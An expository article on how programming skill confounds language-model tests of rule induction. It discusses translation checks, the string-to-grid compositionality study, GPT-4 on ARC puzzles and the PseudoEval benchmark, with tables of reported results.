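# Coding ability as a confound in tests of rule understanding in language models

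## Rules, programs and the coding confound

A rule-understanding test checks whether a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, can work out a general rule from a few examples. The evaluator picks a rule, applies it to several inputs and shows the model the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. The model must then find the rule. Researchers call this inductive reasoning, and many consider it central to human intelligence, so they want to know how well machines do it.

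In many tests of rule understanding, the model must write the rule as a program, which the evaluator runs to see whether it produces the right outputs. If the program is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model missed the rule or found it and made a coding mistake. Programming skill therefore affects a score that evaluators intend as a measure of understanding.

### How the tests work

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, give a formal version of the task. The rule is a function $f$ that turns each input $x$ into its correct output $y$. Rule induction means inferring $f$ from the pairs that the model has seen, and the evaluator keeps back further pairs for scoring. Let $h$ be the text in which the model states its rule. A piece of text cannot transform anything by itself, so the evaluator needs an interpreter $I$ that converts $h$ into a working function. If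 $h$ is code in the programming language Python, running the code does the job. Accuracy on $n$ unseen pairs is then

$$a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[I(h)(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the term after the sum counts 1 when the output matches and 0 when it does not. A stricter figure, task accuracy, is the share of tasks with $a=1$.

A model can produce the output for each new input without stating the rule. It can also state the rule in a sentence, or give a program answer, which is a program that takes any input and returns the output.

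A model's score depends on the format of its answers. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on List Functions, a collection of tasks in which a hidden rule transforms lists of numbers. When GPT-4 wrote the outputs directly, it got 65.1% of them right but solved only 39.6% of the tasks completely. When it wrote one rule in English, which a language model then translated into Python, the figures were 51.6% and 42.4%. Direct answers did better on single outputs but slightly worse on whole tasks, probably because a model answering item by item can switch rules between items, whereas a program applies one rule throughout. Although GPT-4 stated its rules in English, its score still depended on the translation into code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that mistranslation could add errors. They read through the programs and found that these often matched the English rules,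 but they did not measure how often.

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is among the most prominent tests of rule induction. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. As Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply it to a test grid and produce the exact result. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours, and models usually receive them as tables of integers. The transformations draw on notions such as objects, number and simple spatial relations, which Chollet took to be close to innate in people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, now outscore humans on the original ARC. The standard answer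 is a grid, but an evaluator can instead ask for a program that transforms any input grid. Qiu and colleagues scored rules for a five-by-five version of the puzzles by running them as Python.

### Why evaluators ask for programs

Output grids and lists show what a model produced, but researchers can only guess the rule it used. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, wanted to see the rule itself. They chose an ordinary programming language because it was unambiguous and models could already write it without special instruction.

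A rule written as a program is less ambiguous than one written in English. "Keep the bigger numbers" could mean bigger than the first number, bigger than the average or bigger than the neighbour on the left, but a program does one definite thing with each list. A computer can also check thousands of programs without a human judge, whereas Beger and colleagues had to classify the English rules they collected by hand.

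A program can be weak evidence of a rule, because a model can write one that just stores the examples it was shown and returns the output for each. This is called enumeration. Testing the program on new inputs normally reveals it, but in the task that Xu and colleagues designed, the models saw all sixteen possible inputs, so a table of sixteen entries would have been correct. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the size of the mappings in each program as well as its errors.

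### What one score covers

Getting from the examples to a score takes four steps. The model must first find the rule, then formulate it precisely enough to settle every case, including ties and empty lists. Next, it must code the rule with the right operators, indices and order of operations. Finally, the evaluator's computer must run the program. This step can fail if the function has an unexpected name or exceeds a time limit.

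If a program comes out right only when every step succeeds, the chance of a correct program is a product:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{formulated}\mid\text{found})\times P(\text{coded}\mid\text{formulated})\times P(\text{runs}\mid\text{coded}).$$

The evaluator sees only the left-hand side. Suppose a model scores 60% and, for simplicity, that formulation and running never fail. The model may have found 60% of the rules and coded all of those correctly, found every rule and coded 60% of them correctly, or found 75% and coded 80% of those correctly. Models with these very different abilities would all get the same score.

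The same problem can occur within a single task. Take the rule "keep the numbers greater than the first one", which turns [4,7,2,9] into [7,9]. In Python, the core of a correct program is `[x for x in xs if x > xs[0]]`, where `xs` is the input list and `xs[0]` its first number. If the model submits this line with `>=` in place of `>`, the program returns [4,7,9] and fails. The model may have inferred the wrong rule, "keep the numbers that are at least as large as the first one", and coded it correctly, or it may have inferred the right rule and written the wrong comparison operator. Either mistake produces the same program and a score of zero.

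Running the program on the original examples would reveal an error, but not whether the mistake lay in the rule or in the operator. The first number is always at least as large as itself, so the faulty program keeps it in every list and gets every example wrong. Given execution feedback, meaning error messages or failed examples that the evaluator returns to the model, the model might well repair the program, but the repair would not show which mistake it had made.

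Tests can miss some wrong rules. The rule "drop the first number, then drop everything smaller than it" also turns [4,7,2,9] into [7,9]. It gives a wrong answer only if the first number appears again. For [4,7,4,9], it gives [7,4,9] instead of [7,9]. If the test lists contain no repeats, the wrong rule passes every test. A model would also pass if it settled on the "at least" rule and then wrote `>` by mistake. Because two errors can cancel out in this way, the product above is only an approximation.

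### Performance, competence and irrelevant difficulty

A confound is a factor that influences the measured result alongside the factor under study, so that the researcher cannot tell which is responsible. The coding confound is the possibility that a model scores low on answers written as programs because it programs poorly rather than because it fails to understand the rule. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They kept to a simple task because of it and ran a translation check, a control experiment in which the model gets the correct rule in words and only has to write the program.

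Linguists and psychologists distinguished what a system knows from what it does before language models existed. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls the knowledge "competence" and the observable behaviour "performance", and uses "performance constraints" for whatever prevents the knowledge from showing. For example, an English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate "swim".

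Two of his examples had opposite results. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists removed that constraint by showing infants objects floating without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised, so they had knowledge that their handling of toys did not show. In the other example, chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, and their vocal tract might have been the reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the failure remained without the constraint, a real lack of competence became more credible. Removing the need to write code could likewise reveal understanding in a language model or make a real lack of it more credible, and nobody can know which without doing the experiment.

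Saying that a model "knows" something may assume too much about a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their view, AI researchers apply the distinction unevenly, often doubting that a good score shows competence but rarely doubting that a bad score shows its absence. They call the second habit auxiliary oversight.

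*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses a term from psychology, "auxiliary task demands", for challenges unrelated to the capacity a task is supposed to measure. It distinguishes these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult. Putting the same sums into word problems changes the demands, because a child must also read and interpret a story. In a rule test, a more intricate rule makes the rule itself harder to understand, while having to write Python adds an auxiliary demand.

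Hu and Frank also measured which models such demands affect most. They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) on abilities such as analogical reasoning and grammar, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each. In the more demanding grammar test, they asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding one, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences. The more demanding tests generally gave lower scores. The gap tended to be larger for smaller models, and this relationship was statistically significant in three of the four domains.

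If writing code has the same effect, ranking models by their program answers partly measures coding ability, and weaker models look worse at finding rules than they are. This is an inference, since none of the study's comparisons involved code. Coding may also matter less for a model trained heavily in programming than these results would suggest.

Code can help a model as well as hinder it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-analogy puzzles, on which models did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One side attributed this to a lack of analogical reasoning. The other replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which the models could not do reliably without a Python interpreter. When a model answers with a program, the computer does the counting.

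Both effects are forms of what educational testers call construct-irrelevant variance. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses the term for variation in scores that comes from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure (the "construct"). It includes irrelevant difficulty, as when hard reading passages lower poor readers' history marks, and irrelevant easiness, as when a clue in the wording gives the answer away. Evaluators measuring rule induction have reason to worry about both when models answer with programs.

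Whether coding is irrelevant depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Messick himself calls the question tricky and contentious. Skill in communicating mathematics may be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, a firm that wants software to write spreadsheet formulas from examples needs a model that can both find the rule and code it, so the combined score is the right measure. One could also object, on more principled grounds, that a model which cannot decide between `>` and `>=` has not fully grasped the rule, because the rule includes how to treat ties. This objection has some force when the model is formulating the rule, but much less when the program fails because of a misplaced index or a misspelled function name.

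Millière and Rathkopf separate these issues. They call a requirement a genuine demand if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. An experiment can establish whether a coding requirement lowers performance, but deciding whether it is independent of rule understanding requires an argument about what "understanding a rule" means.

### What "understanding a rule" can mean

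Experiments have to define understanding as something a model can visibly do. A model could state the list rule above ("keep the numbers greater than the first one") or code it. It could also apply the rule to a new list without writing code (rule application), turning [5,3,8] into [8]. Or it could recognise a violation by rejecting the claim that [5,3,8] gives [5,8].

When a model states a rule, a reader has to judge whether the wording is right. To apply a rule, the model must carry out every step correctly, which gets harder as the lists get longer. Recognising a violation requires the model to produce the least. Research suggests that such choices can reveal knowledge that children don't show when they have to produce an answer themselves, but a model that answers yes or no at random will be right about half the time.

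In practice, a model can also do well on one of these abilities and badly on the other. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose rules and then apply them itself, in place of an interpreter. On one set of problems, which involved translating commands in an invented language, this reduced accuracy from more than 80% to almost zero. Xu and colleagues found the opposite gap. On their easiest type of rule, Qwen-Max produced every unseen grid correctly, but its programs for rules of that type were wrong on about half of the inputs on average. GPT-4 would therefore have looked incompetent if tested only on applying rules, as would Qwen-Max if tested only on writing programs.

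## Supplying the rule in words and asking only for the program

A translation check gives the model the rule in words and asks only for the program, so the model does not have to infer the rule from examples. If a model fails when it has only the examples but writes correct programs from the stated rules, weak coding is unlikely to explain the failures. If it fails both times, weak coding would have lowered its original score even if it had found every rule.

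### The procedure

For each rule in the original test, the evaluator writes a description that specifies the output for every input. For the list rule "keep the numbers greater than the first one", the description might be "Return all numbers strictly greater than the first number, in their original order. If there are none, return an empty list." The model receives this description and a request for a Python function. The evaluator runs the function on the inputs of the original test, with the same time limit and standard of correctness. The translation rate is the share of rules for which the model writes a correct program.

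The description does the finding and the formulating for the model, so the translation rate estimates only the last two factors of the earlier product:

$$P(\text{coded}\mid\text{formulated})\times P(\text{runs}\mid\text{coded}).$$

If the model writes `>=` when the stated rule says "strictly greater than", it either misread the rule or miscoded it. The evaluator knows that the model did not infer a wrong rule from examples, because the rule was given in words.

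Supplying the rule in words isolates coding ability only if the description is complete, because even a good programmer will fail with an incomplete one. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), a model first describes a grid puzzle's rule in words, then writes a program using that description as a hint. One such hint was to expand or duplicate coloured shapes "according to the specified pattern", but it included no pattern. If the resulting program is wrong, the description is at least as likely to be the cause as the coding.

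A high translation rate makes weak coding an unlikely explanation for low scores, at least for those rules in that wording. A low rate means that the model would often have failed even if it had found the rule, but it doesn't show whether the model found the rule.

### The string-to-grid task

Xu and colleagues ran both the original test and a translation check on the same kind of rule. They wanted to measure compositionality, which means that a whole depends only on its parts and how they combine, as the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and grammar. A model that detects this property in a set of examples can describe them all with a few separate facts about the parts.

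In their task, the input is a string of four letters. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H, which makes sixteen possible strings. The output is a four-by-four grid in which every cell holds a dot or a star. Each letter controls its own four cells, and switching the letter (from A to B, say) flips all four.

The four layouts differ in which cells a letter controls. In the Horizontal layout, the first letter controls the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. Each letter controls a column in the Vertical layout, a two-by-two square in the Block layout, and four cells that can lie anywhere in the grid in the Random layout. Xu and colleagues drew 30 different functions for each layout, showed the models all sixteen examples of each function, and asked for a Python program that described how the outputs arose.

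Since enumeration would get every output right here, Xu and colleagues needed a score that distinguished a rule from a list.

### How the score works

Xu and colleagues started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. If the outputs depend on the inputs in a simple, compositional way, a short program can produce the outputs from the inputs. No procedure can compute this shortest length in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. Raw program length is a poor measure because it grows with long variable names and extra spacing, so they instead counted the facts about letters and cells that a program contains.

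They imagined each program $P$ rewritten in a standard form, $P^+$, whose core is a table of mappings. A mapping such as "A gives `.*.*` in the first row" links one letter to four cells and has size 5. If mapping $z$ links $n_z$ letters to $m_z$ cells, the size of the whole table is

$$L(P^+)=\sum_z (n_z+m_z).$$

The most compact correct table maps each of the eight letters separately, for a size of $8\times(1+4)=40$. Enumeration needs sixteen mappings from a full string to a full grid, for a size of $16\times(4+16)=320$.

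Let $E(P)$ be the number of the sixteen inputs for which the program gives a wrong grid. To repair the table, one would have to add a full mapping of size 20 for each error, so

$$L(P)=L(P^+)+20\,E(P).$$

Xu and colleagues converted this total into a score from 0 to 100:

$$C(P)=100\times\frac{320-L(P)}{280},$$

where they treated totals below 40 as 40 and totals above 320 as 320. A program with a table of size 100 and two errors has $L(P)=140$ and scores about 64. Enumeration scores 0 even though every output is right.

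A single error in a compact program can spoil many outputs. Suppose a program has the ideal table of size 40, except for a dot in place of one star in the pattern for A. Half of the sixteen strings contain A, so eight grids come out wrong, $L(P)$ rises to 200 and the score falls from 100 to about 43. A second error, in the pattern for C, leaves only four correct grids and a score of about 14. In a list of sixteen complete grids, the same error would spoil one output. A model that has found the rule but codes carelessly can therefore get more outputs wrong than a model that copied out the examples.

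Xu and colleagues found the size of the table by parsing each program automatically. They looked for letters and cells in dictionaries (Python's lookup tables), in conditions and on single lines of code, and counted a repeated combination of letters only once. In one of their illustrations, the first letter determines the first row, the third letter determines the third row, and the second and fourth letters together determine the other two rows. The letters add 12 to the table and the cells add 48, for a total size of 60. A program of this size with no errors would score about 93. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their parsing rules may not cover every style of program.

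### Scores from the examples alone

The eleven models in the base experiment came out between August 2024 and March 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The first six models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Horizontal score | Block score | Vertical score | Random score | Random table size | Random errors (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 270.0 | 5.1 |
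| QwQ-Plus | 44.0 | 2.9 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 181.3 | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 19.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 278.5 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 | 318.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 | 292.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 192.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 239.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 46.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 111.3 | 15.9 |
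| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 295.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 134.0 | 15.4 |

Five of the six reasoning models did well on Horizontal, and no model did well on Random. Models scored low on Random for very different reasons. Qwen-Max wrote short programs that were almost always wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were almost always right but mostly long. Three perfectly compact programs and 27 complete enumerations would give exactly Gemini's average table size of 292 and average score of 10.

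Xu and colleagues suspect that the order of the layouts reflects how the models read a grid. A model receives a grid as a line of text, row after row. In this text, the cells that one letter controls are adjacent in the Horizontal layout, split into two pieces in the Block layout, and split into four in the Vertical layout. The pattern may therefore be harder to notice when the cells are split up, even though two strings that differ in a single letter always reveal which cells that letter controls.

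Coding habits could produce much the same order. A natural way to write the program is to build the grid one row at a time, and in the Horizontal layout each row needs only one letter. In the Vertical layout, every row contains one cell for each of the four letters. A program that looks up whole rows there needs all sixteen letter combinations, and its table reaches size 320, the same as for enumeration. To score well there, the model has to set individual cells. The higher-scoring programs that Xu and colleagues examined typically assigned each letter an unbroken piece of a single row, which fits both explanations.

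A further experiment better separates rule induction from coding. Xu and colleagues kept the Horizontal layout but shuffled the rows, so that the first letter might control the third row. The ideal program still has eight mappings of the same size, and only the row numbers differ. If coding were the main obstacle, scores should have stayed about the same, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.8 to 26.5, o1-mini from 94.5 to 56.7 and o3-mini from 95.7 to 73.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than six points. Among the programs with many errors, Xu and colleagues typically found ones that still matched the first letter with the first row, which means the models had coded a wrong rule. This is good evidence that rule induction was a difficulty in the task, and it does not depend on the translation check.

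### Scores with the rule supplied

For the check, Xu and colleagues described the rules fully in natural language and told the models to write them as programs. They used the Random layout because the models had done badly on it. The original DeepSeek models were no longer available through DeepSeek's own service, so they replaced them with DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with or without reasoning, and repeated the base experiment on it. The other models tested were QwQ-Plus and Qwen-Max.

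All four scored 0.0 on Random when given only the examples. The table shows the share of outputs they got right in that condition, calculated from their average errors, next to their accuracy when given the rule in words.

| Model | Errors from examples (of 16) | Outputs right from examples | Accuracy with the rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 6.30 | 61% | 100% |
| QwQ-Plus | 9.20 | 43% | 100% |
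| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-reasoning | 5.37 | 66% | 98.33% |
| Qwen-Max | 14.77 | 8% | 98.33% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models program well enough for this task and that programming ability does not distort their estimates of compositionality.

The paper does not define "accuracy" here or give the number of trials. The figure of 98.33% cannot be a share of 30 programs, since one failure would give 96.67%. It could be 59 correct programs out of 60, or 472 correct outputs out of 480, the total for 30 functions with sixteen inputs each. In the second case, a single program with a faulty pattern for one letter could account for all eight errors, and the translation rate would be 29 out of 30. If the errors fell in eight different programs, the rate would be only 22 out of 30, or 73%. The choice of measure matters little for the two models that reached 100%, although with so few programs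 their long-run failure rate could still be above zero.

### How far the conclusion holds

The result is convincing for wrong outputs from the four models checked. Qwen-Max went from getting almost everything wrong to almost everything right, and the main change was that it no longer had to find the rule. It also did not do well on Random without code. When Xu and colleagues gave the four models eight examples and asked them to write unseen grids directly, none got more than 30% right.

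Testing only the Random layout is a minor weakness. Random is probably the layout that takes the most work to code from a description, because the program has to place 32 dots and stars at scattered positions. A model that can do this should also be able to code a rule in which each letter fills a row.

The choice of models is a bigger problem, because the check left out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the most errors on Random. GPT-4o's results on Horizontal are particularly hard to interpret. Its tables there averaged 46.7 in size, close to the ideal 40, but its programs got 15.7 of the sixteen outputs wrong. GPT-4o may have found no rule at all. However, a program with one faulty pattern for each of the four letters would also get fifteen outputs wrong, and a formatting mistake, such as an extra blank line in the grid, could make all sixteen wrong. Xu and colleagues do not report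 which of these happened.

Qwen-Max's results make weak coding a less likely explanation. It also wrote short programs with many errors on Random, but it coded well once it was given the rule. However, this doesn't show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku could do the same, and the check would have been most useful for those two models.

The check also doesn't explain why some models that could write working programs didn't write compact rules, and so scored low. From the examples alone, o3-mini made about two errors in 480 outputs on Random (99.6% accuracy). If accuracy in the check means the share of correct outputs, o3-mini did better without a description than Qwen-Max did with one. But o3-mini scored only 0.7, because nearly all of its programs were enumerations.

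o3-mini may have failed to find the rule and copied the examples instead. It may also have noticed the pattern and still copied them because that was a safe choice. As Xu and colleagues describe the task, a program has to produce the right output for every input, and copying the examples does that. They do not mention asking for compact code, and their article does not give the wording of the prompts.

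Xu and colleagues' own test of different prompts suggests that wording could matter. They tried three styles of prompt on the Horizontal layout, and the average table size for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was 81, 53 and 41. Errors were higher with the two prompts that produced smaller tables, so the overall scores stayed between 58 and 65 and the ranking of the four models did not change. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts do not affect their conclusions, which is fair for the ranking. But tables were about twice as large with one prompt as with another, so table size partly reflects how the model interpreted the request. Nobody knows whether o3-mini would have written compact programs on Random if the prompt had asked for them.

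Xu and colleagues could easily compute $C(P)$, as well as accuracy, for the programs from the check. Scores near 100 would show that the models can write the compact program once they know the rule. The researchers could also easily repeat the original test with an explicit request for the smallest possible table, which would show how much of the enumeration came from the instructions.

### What the description gives away

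An evaluator's description of a Random function might begin: "If the first letter is A, put stars in row 1, column 2 and row 4, column 3, and dots in row 2, column 2 and row 3, column 4. If it is B, swap the stars and dots in these cells." Three similar passages would cover the second, third and fourth letters. A programmer could copy this almost line by line into a dictionary. The description contains the rule, but it also divides the problem into four independent parts and names the cells in each.

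A model that starts from the examples has to make this division itself, and it may arrive at a correct rule in a form that is harder to code. It might notice that the second row depends on the second and fourth letters together, which is true if each letter controls some of the row's cells. But the program then needs a case for each pair of letters, which makes errors more likely. The translation check measures how well the model codes the evaluator's version of the rule, which is often tidier than the model's own. When it is, the translation rate overestimates how often the model would correctly code the rules it finds itself.

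The model also has less to do in the check. In the original test, it has to compare sixteen examples, keep track of what it has found and write the program in a single answer. If it makes more coding mistakes under this load, the translation rate will again be too high. The rate can also be too low, because a person may describe a rule in terms that are hard for the model to translate, when the model would have used wording closer to code.

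In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) apply a similar control to competitive programming. They collected 83 problems in the style of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each with an editorial in which an expert explains the solution in natural language, and tested 19 language models on them. Some models solved more problems when they wrote their own editorial before the code. The gains were substantially larger with the expert's editorial, but the models still had trouble implementing the solutions.

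The models in that study failed both because they often lacked a correct and complete solution and because they failed to code solutions they had. The near-perfect results of Xu and colleagues therefore may not hold for harder programs, and researchers have since measured much lower translation rates on some ARC puzzles.

A programming contest editorial adds a method to a problem that already states what the program should do, whereas the rule supplied in a rule-understanding test may give only the desired result. "Return the largest connected shape" is a complete rule if "connected" has a clear meaning, but the model still has to devise a way to find connected shapes. If the evaluator supplies the steps of the search, the check becomes easier and no longer tests that part of programming. Without those steps, a failure may come from weak algorithm design rather than a coding error such as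 a misplaced index. Both problems belong to the coding confound, since neither is a failure to understand the rule, but the evaluator should know which of them the check includes.

### Choices in designing a check

Researchers can write the descriptions by hand, fill in a template from the function's parameters, or collect them from people who have solved the task. Templates work well for artificial rules such as those in the string-to-grid task, because they leave no case out. People's descriptions are closer to how a solver would put the rule, but they contain gaps. A researcher who has just written the reference program may unknowingly describe the program instead of the rule. One safeguard is to check whether people who have not seen the examples can produce the right outputs from the descriptions.

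More detailed prompts usually help, but not always. *More Than a Score* (2025) reports that code generation improved as prompts became more specific. It classifies prompt details, separating the required behaviour from guidance on how to structure the solution, and an evaluator can use the same distinction to decide what a rule description should contain. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models on easy and hard programming problems and found that detailed specifications did not necessarily lead to better code. In one example, a model wrote incorrect code from a well-formed prompt and correct code from an underspecified one. A single wording can therefore make the translation rate misleadingly high or low. Testing two or three independent wordings of each rule would show how much the rate depends on phrasing.

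The evaluator also has to decide whether to show the examples along with the rule. Examples can clarify ambiguous wording and keep the check closer to the original test. But a model that sees them can ignore the stated rule, especially if the prompt presents it only as a hint, as the prompt in *Hypothesis Search* does. In the string-to-grid task, a model with all sixteen examples could pass the check by enumerating them. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they included the examples. Even if they did, enumeration is unlikely to explain their results, because the same models had the examples in the base experiment and got between 34% and 92% of the outputs wrong. The best solution is to run the check both with and without examples.

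The model must get the same number of attempts as in the original test. Suppose a model codes a supplied rule correctly 80% of the time. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%. If the original test allowed only one attempt, a translation rate of 99% would hide coding errors that could have made the model fail on a fifth of the rules it found. Execution feedback can also hide coding errors if the original test didn't provide it, because a model that sees which examples its program failed can correct its mistakes.

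## What happens when harder rules are supplied

The string-to-grid rules are easy to code once stated, because each letter always controls the same cells. ARC rules are less regular. A program may have to find a shape in a table of integers and work out where it ends before it can move or recolour it, so coding the rule can take a good deal of work even when the rule is known. The outcome of a translation check depends on how hard the rule is to code, as well as on the model and the wording of the description.

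### GPT-4 on ARC puzzles

In 2023, *Hypothesis Search* tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles picked at random from ARC's training set. For each puzzle, GPT-4 received the example grids as arrays of numbers and wrote 64 candidate rules in English. Testing one candidate could cost up to 1.50 US dollars, so the researchers shortened the list before any coding began. In one version, GPT-4 condensed the candidates into eight. In another, a person read the candidates and picked a correct one, if there was one.

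GPT-4 then wrote eight Python programs for each remaining rule, and the researchers ran them on the puzzle's examples. If no program reproduced every example, GPT-4 received the error messages or wrong outputs and revised its code, for up to three rounds. The program that reproduced the most examples produced the answer for the test grid.

The researchers also put human-written rules for all 100 puzzles through the same coding stage. This was in effect a check on whether GPT-4 could translate a rule into code, although it saw the examples along with the rule. For comparison, they had GPT-4 work from the examples alone. It either wrote the output grid directly or wrote 64 programs, and the researchers kept the program that passed the most examples.

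| What GPT-4 worked from | Form of the answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Output grid | 17% |
| Examples only | Program | 23% |
| Eight rules condensed from its own 64 | Program | 30% |
| A correct rule that a person picked from its own 64 | Program | 33% |
| Human-written rule | Program | 45% |
| Human-written rule | Output grid | 19% |

Even with a human-written rule, GPT-4 failed to produce a working program for 55 of the 100 puzzles. A model with the same coding ability that had found every rule might therefore have scored below 50%, and an evaluator who read the score as a measure of understanding would have badly underestimated it. (The researchers describe the 33% for human-selected rules as "on par" with the result for human-written ones, but their own table gives 45% for the latter.)

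GPT-4's own rules lead to a similar conclusion. GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules for each puzzle, and a person decided which was correct. The candidates included a correct rule for 49 puzzles, and GPT-4 turned 33 of these 49 rules (67%) into correct programs. It could not code the other 16, even though it had written them correctly in English. The rate is higher than 45%, probably because puzzles for which GPT-4 can write a correct rule also tend to be easier to program.

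Correct programs did not always depend on a correct description. GPT-4 solved 30 puzzles from its condensed rules, but for two of those puzzles, none of its original 64 candidate rules had been correct. It may have used the examples to make up for a faulty rule.

Execution feedback moderately improved GPT-4's results with human-written rules. It solved 38% of the puzzles before any feedback, 44% after one round and 45% after two, and a third round added nothing. Some of its failures were therefore slips that it could correct when given the wrong output, but most were not, even though it had eight programs to start from.

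Coding also helped GPT-4. When the researchers supplied the human-written rule and asked for the output grid without a program, accuracy was only 19%, hardly better than the 17% for direct answers from the examples alone. A program applies the rule exactly to every cell, and the researchers could test it on the examples before using it, which they couldn't do with an output grid. Almost every program that passed the examples also passed the test grid, so this check reliably filtered out bad code.

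GPT-4 had little trouble coding simpler rules. On 100 tasks from List Functions, the researchers found that a correct rule in English almost always led to a correct Python program, so they had GPT-4 write only one program per rule. On 89 text-editing tasks of the kind that spreadsheet software automates, GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 94.3% of the tasks from the examples alone, and three of the five tasks it missed had mistakes in their examples. Because that score was so close to the maximum, poor coding can't have hidden much understanding on these tasks. In 2023, the coding confound was large for GPT-4 on ARC grids and small on short lists and strings.

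### Descriptions written for people

The human-written rules came from LARC, Acquaviva and colleagues' 2022 collection of people's descriptions of ARC puzzles. A typical description begins with what the reader should see in the input, then gives the size of the output grid and explains how to make it. This is a sensible way to instruct a person, but it may leave out details that a program needs.

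In one of the puzzles, the input has a small coloured pattern on the left and blue squares on the right, and the solver has to reproduce the pattern around each blue square. The description mentions a "color pattern on the left side" without giving its size. A person looking at the grid can see where the pattern ends. GPT-4 took the pattern to be all of the first three columns and wrote a program that failed. When it used its own description of the puzzle, which mentioned a 3x3 coloured square, it wrote a correct program.

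GPT-4 could evidently code this rule, so the failure came from the description. People can leave out details when describing a puzzle to each other because they tend to divide a grid into the same objects and can check their interpretation against the picture. A programmer has to decide whether the pattern includes the black cells around it and what happens when two copies overlap or one runs over the edge. If these questions never come up in the puzzle's examples, the person describing it has no reason to answer them.

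In another puzzle, the rule was to find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular way. GPT-4 failed to code this rule from a correct description, and the researchers remark that people would also find it difficult to program. Here the problem was the coding, since a person can follow an instruction to fill a shape without having a procedure for locating its boundary.

The 45% figure combines both kinds of failure, and the researchers did not count how many belonged to each. It probably underestimates how well GPT-4 would have coded complete descriptions. When the researchers added Parsel, a method that splits a program into parts, generates several versions of each part and tries out the combinations, accuracy with human-written rules rose only to 47.5%. A small gain would be expected if many of the remaining failures came from vague descriptions, because trying more combinations of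 code does not supply a missing detail. It would also be expected if some of the puzzles were too hard for GPT-4 to program.

### Supplying the method as well as the rule

Vagueness is less of a problem if the evaluator supplies the steps of the solution. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, did this with pseudocode, an informal outline of a program that a programmer can follow but a computer cannot run. Their test set, PseudoEval, uses problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. For each problem, they took a popular solution in each of Python, C++ and Rust and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 convert each one into pseudocode. The pseudocode had to be concise, free of language-specific features, and complete enough for a competent programmer to implement.

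Wu and colleagues tested ten models on 333 problems in each language. Most of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, because the researchers were interested in models that are cheap to run. Each model wrote ten programs from the problem statement and ten from the pseudocode. The table gives the average share of correct programs, first from the problem and then from the pseudocode.

| Difficulty | Python | C++ | Rust |
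|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% → 83% | 60% → 80% | 50% → 65% |
| Medium | 29% → 75% | 27% → 64% | 19% → 40% |
| Hard | 9% → 58% | 10% → 42% | 5% → 25% |
| All | 38% → 75% | 35% → 66% | 28% → 46% |

Pseudocode helped most on the hard problems, where the models had rarely found a solution themselves. But with the solution supplied, they still got a quarter of the Python programs and more than half of the Rust programs wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that problem solving is the main bottleneck in Python, while coding holds the models back more in C++ and Rust. They link the weaker Rust results to the smaller amount of Rust code available for training.

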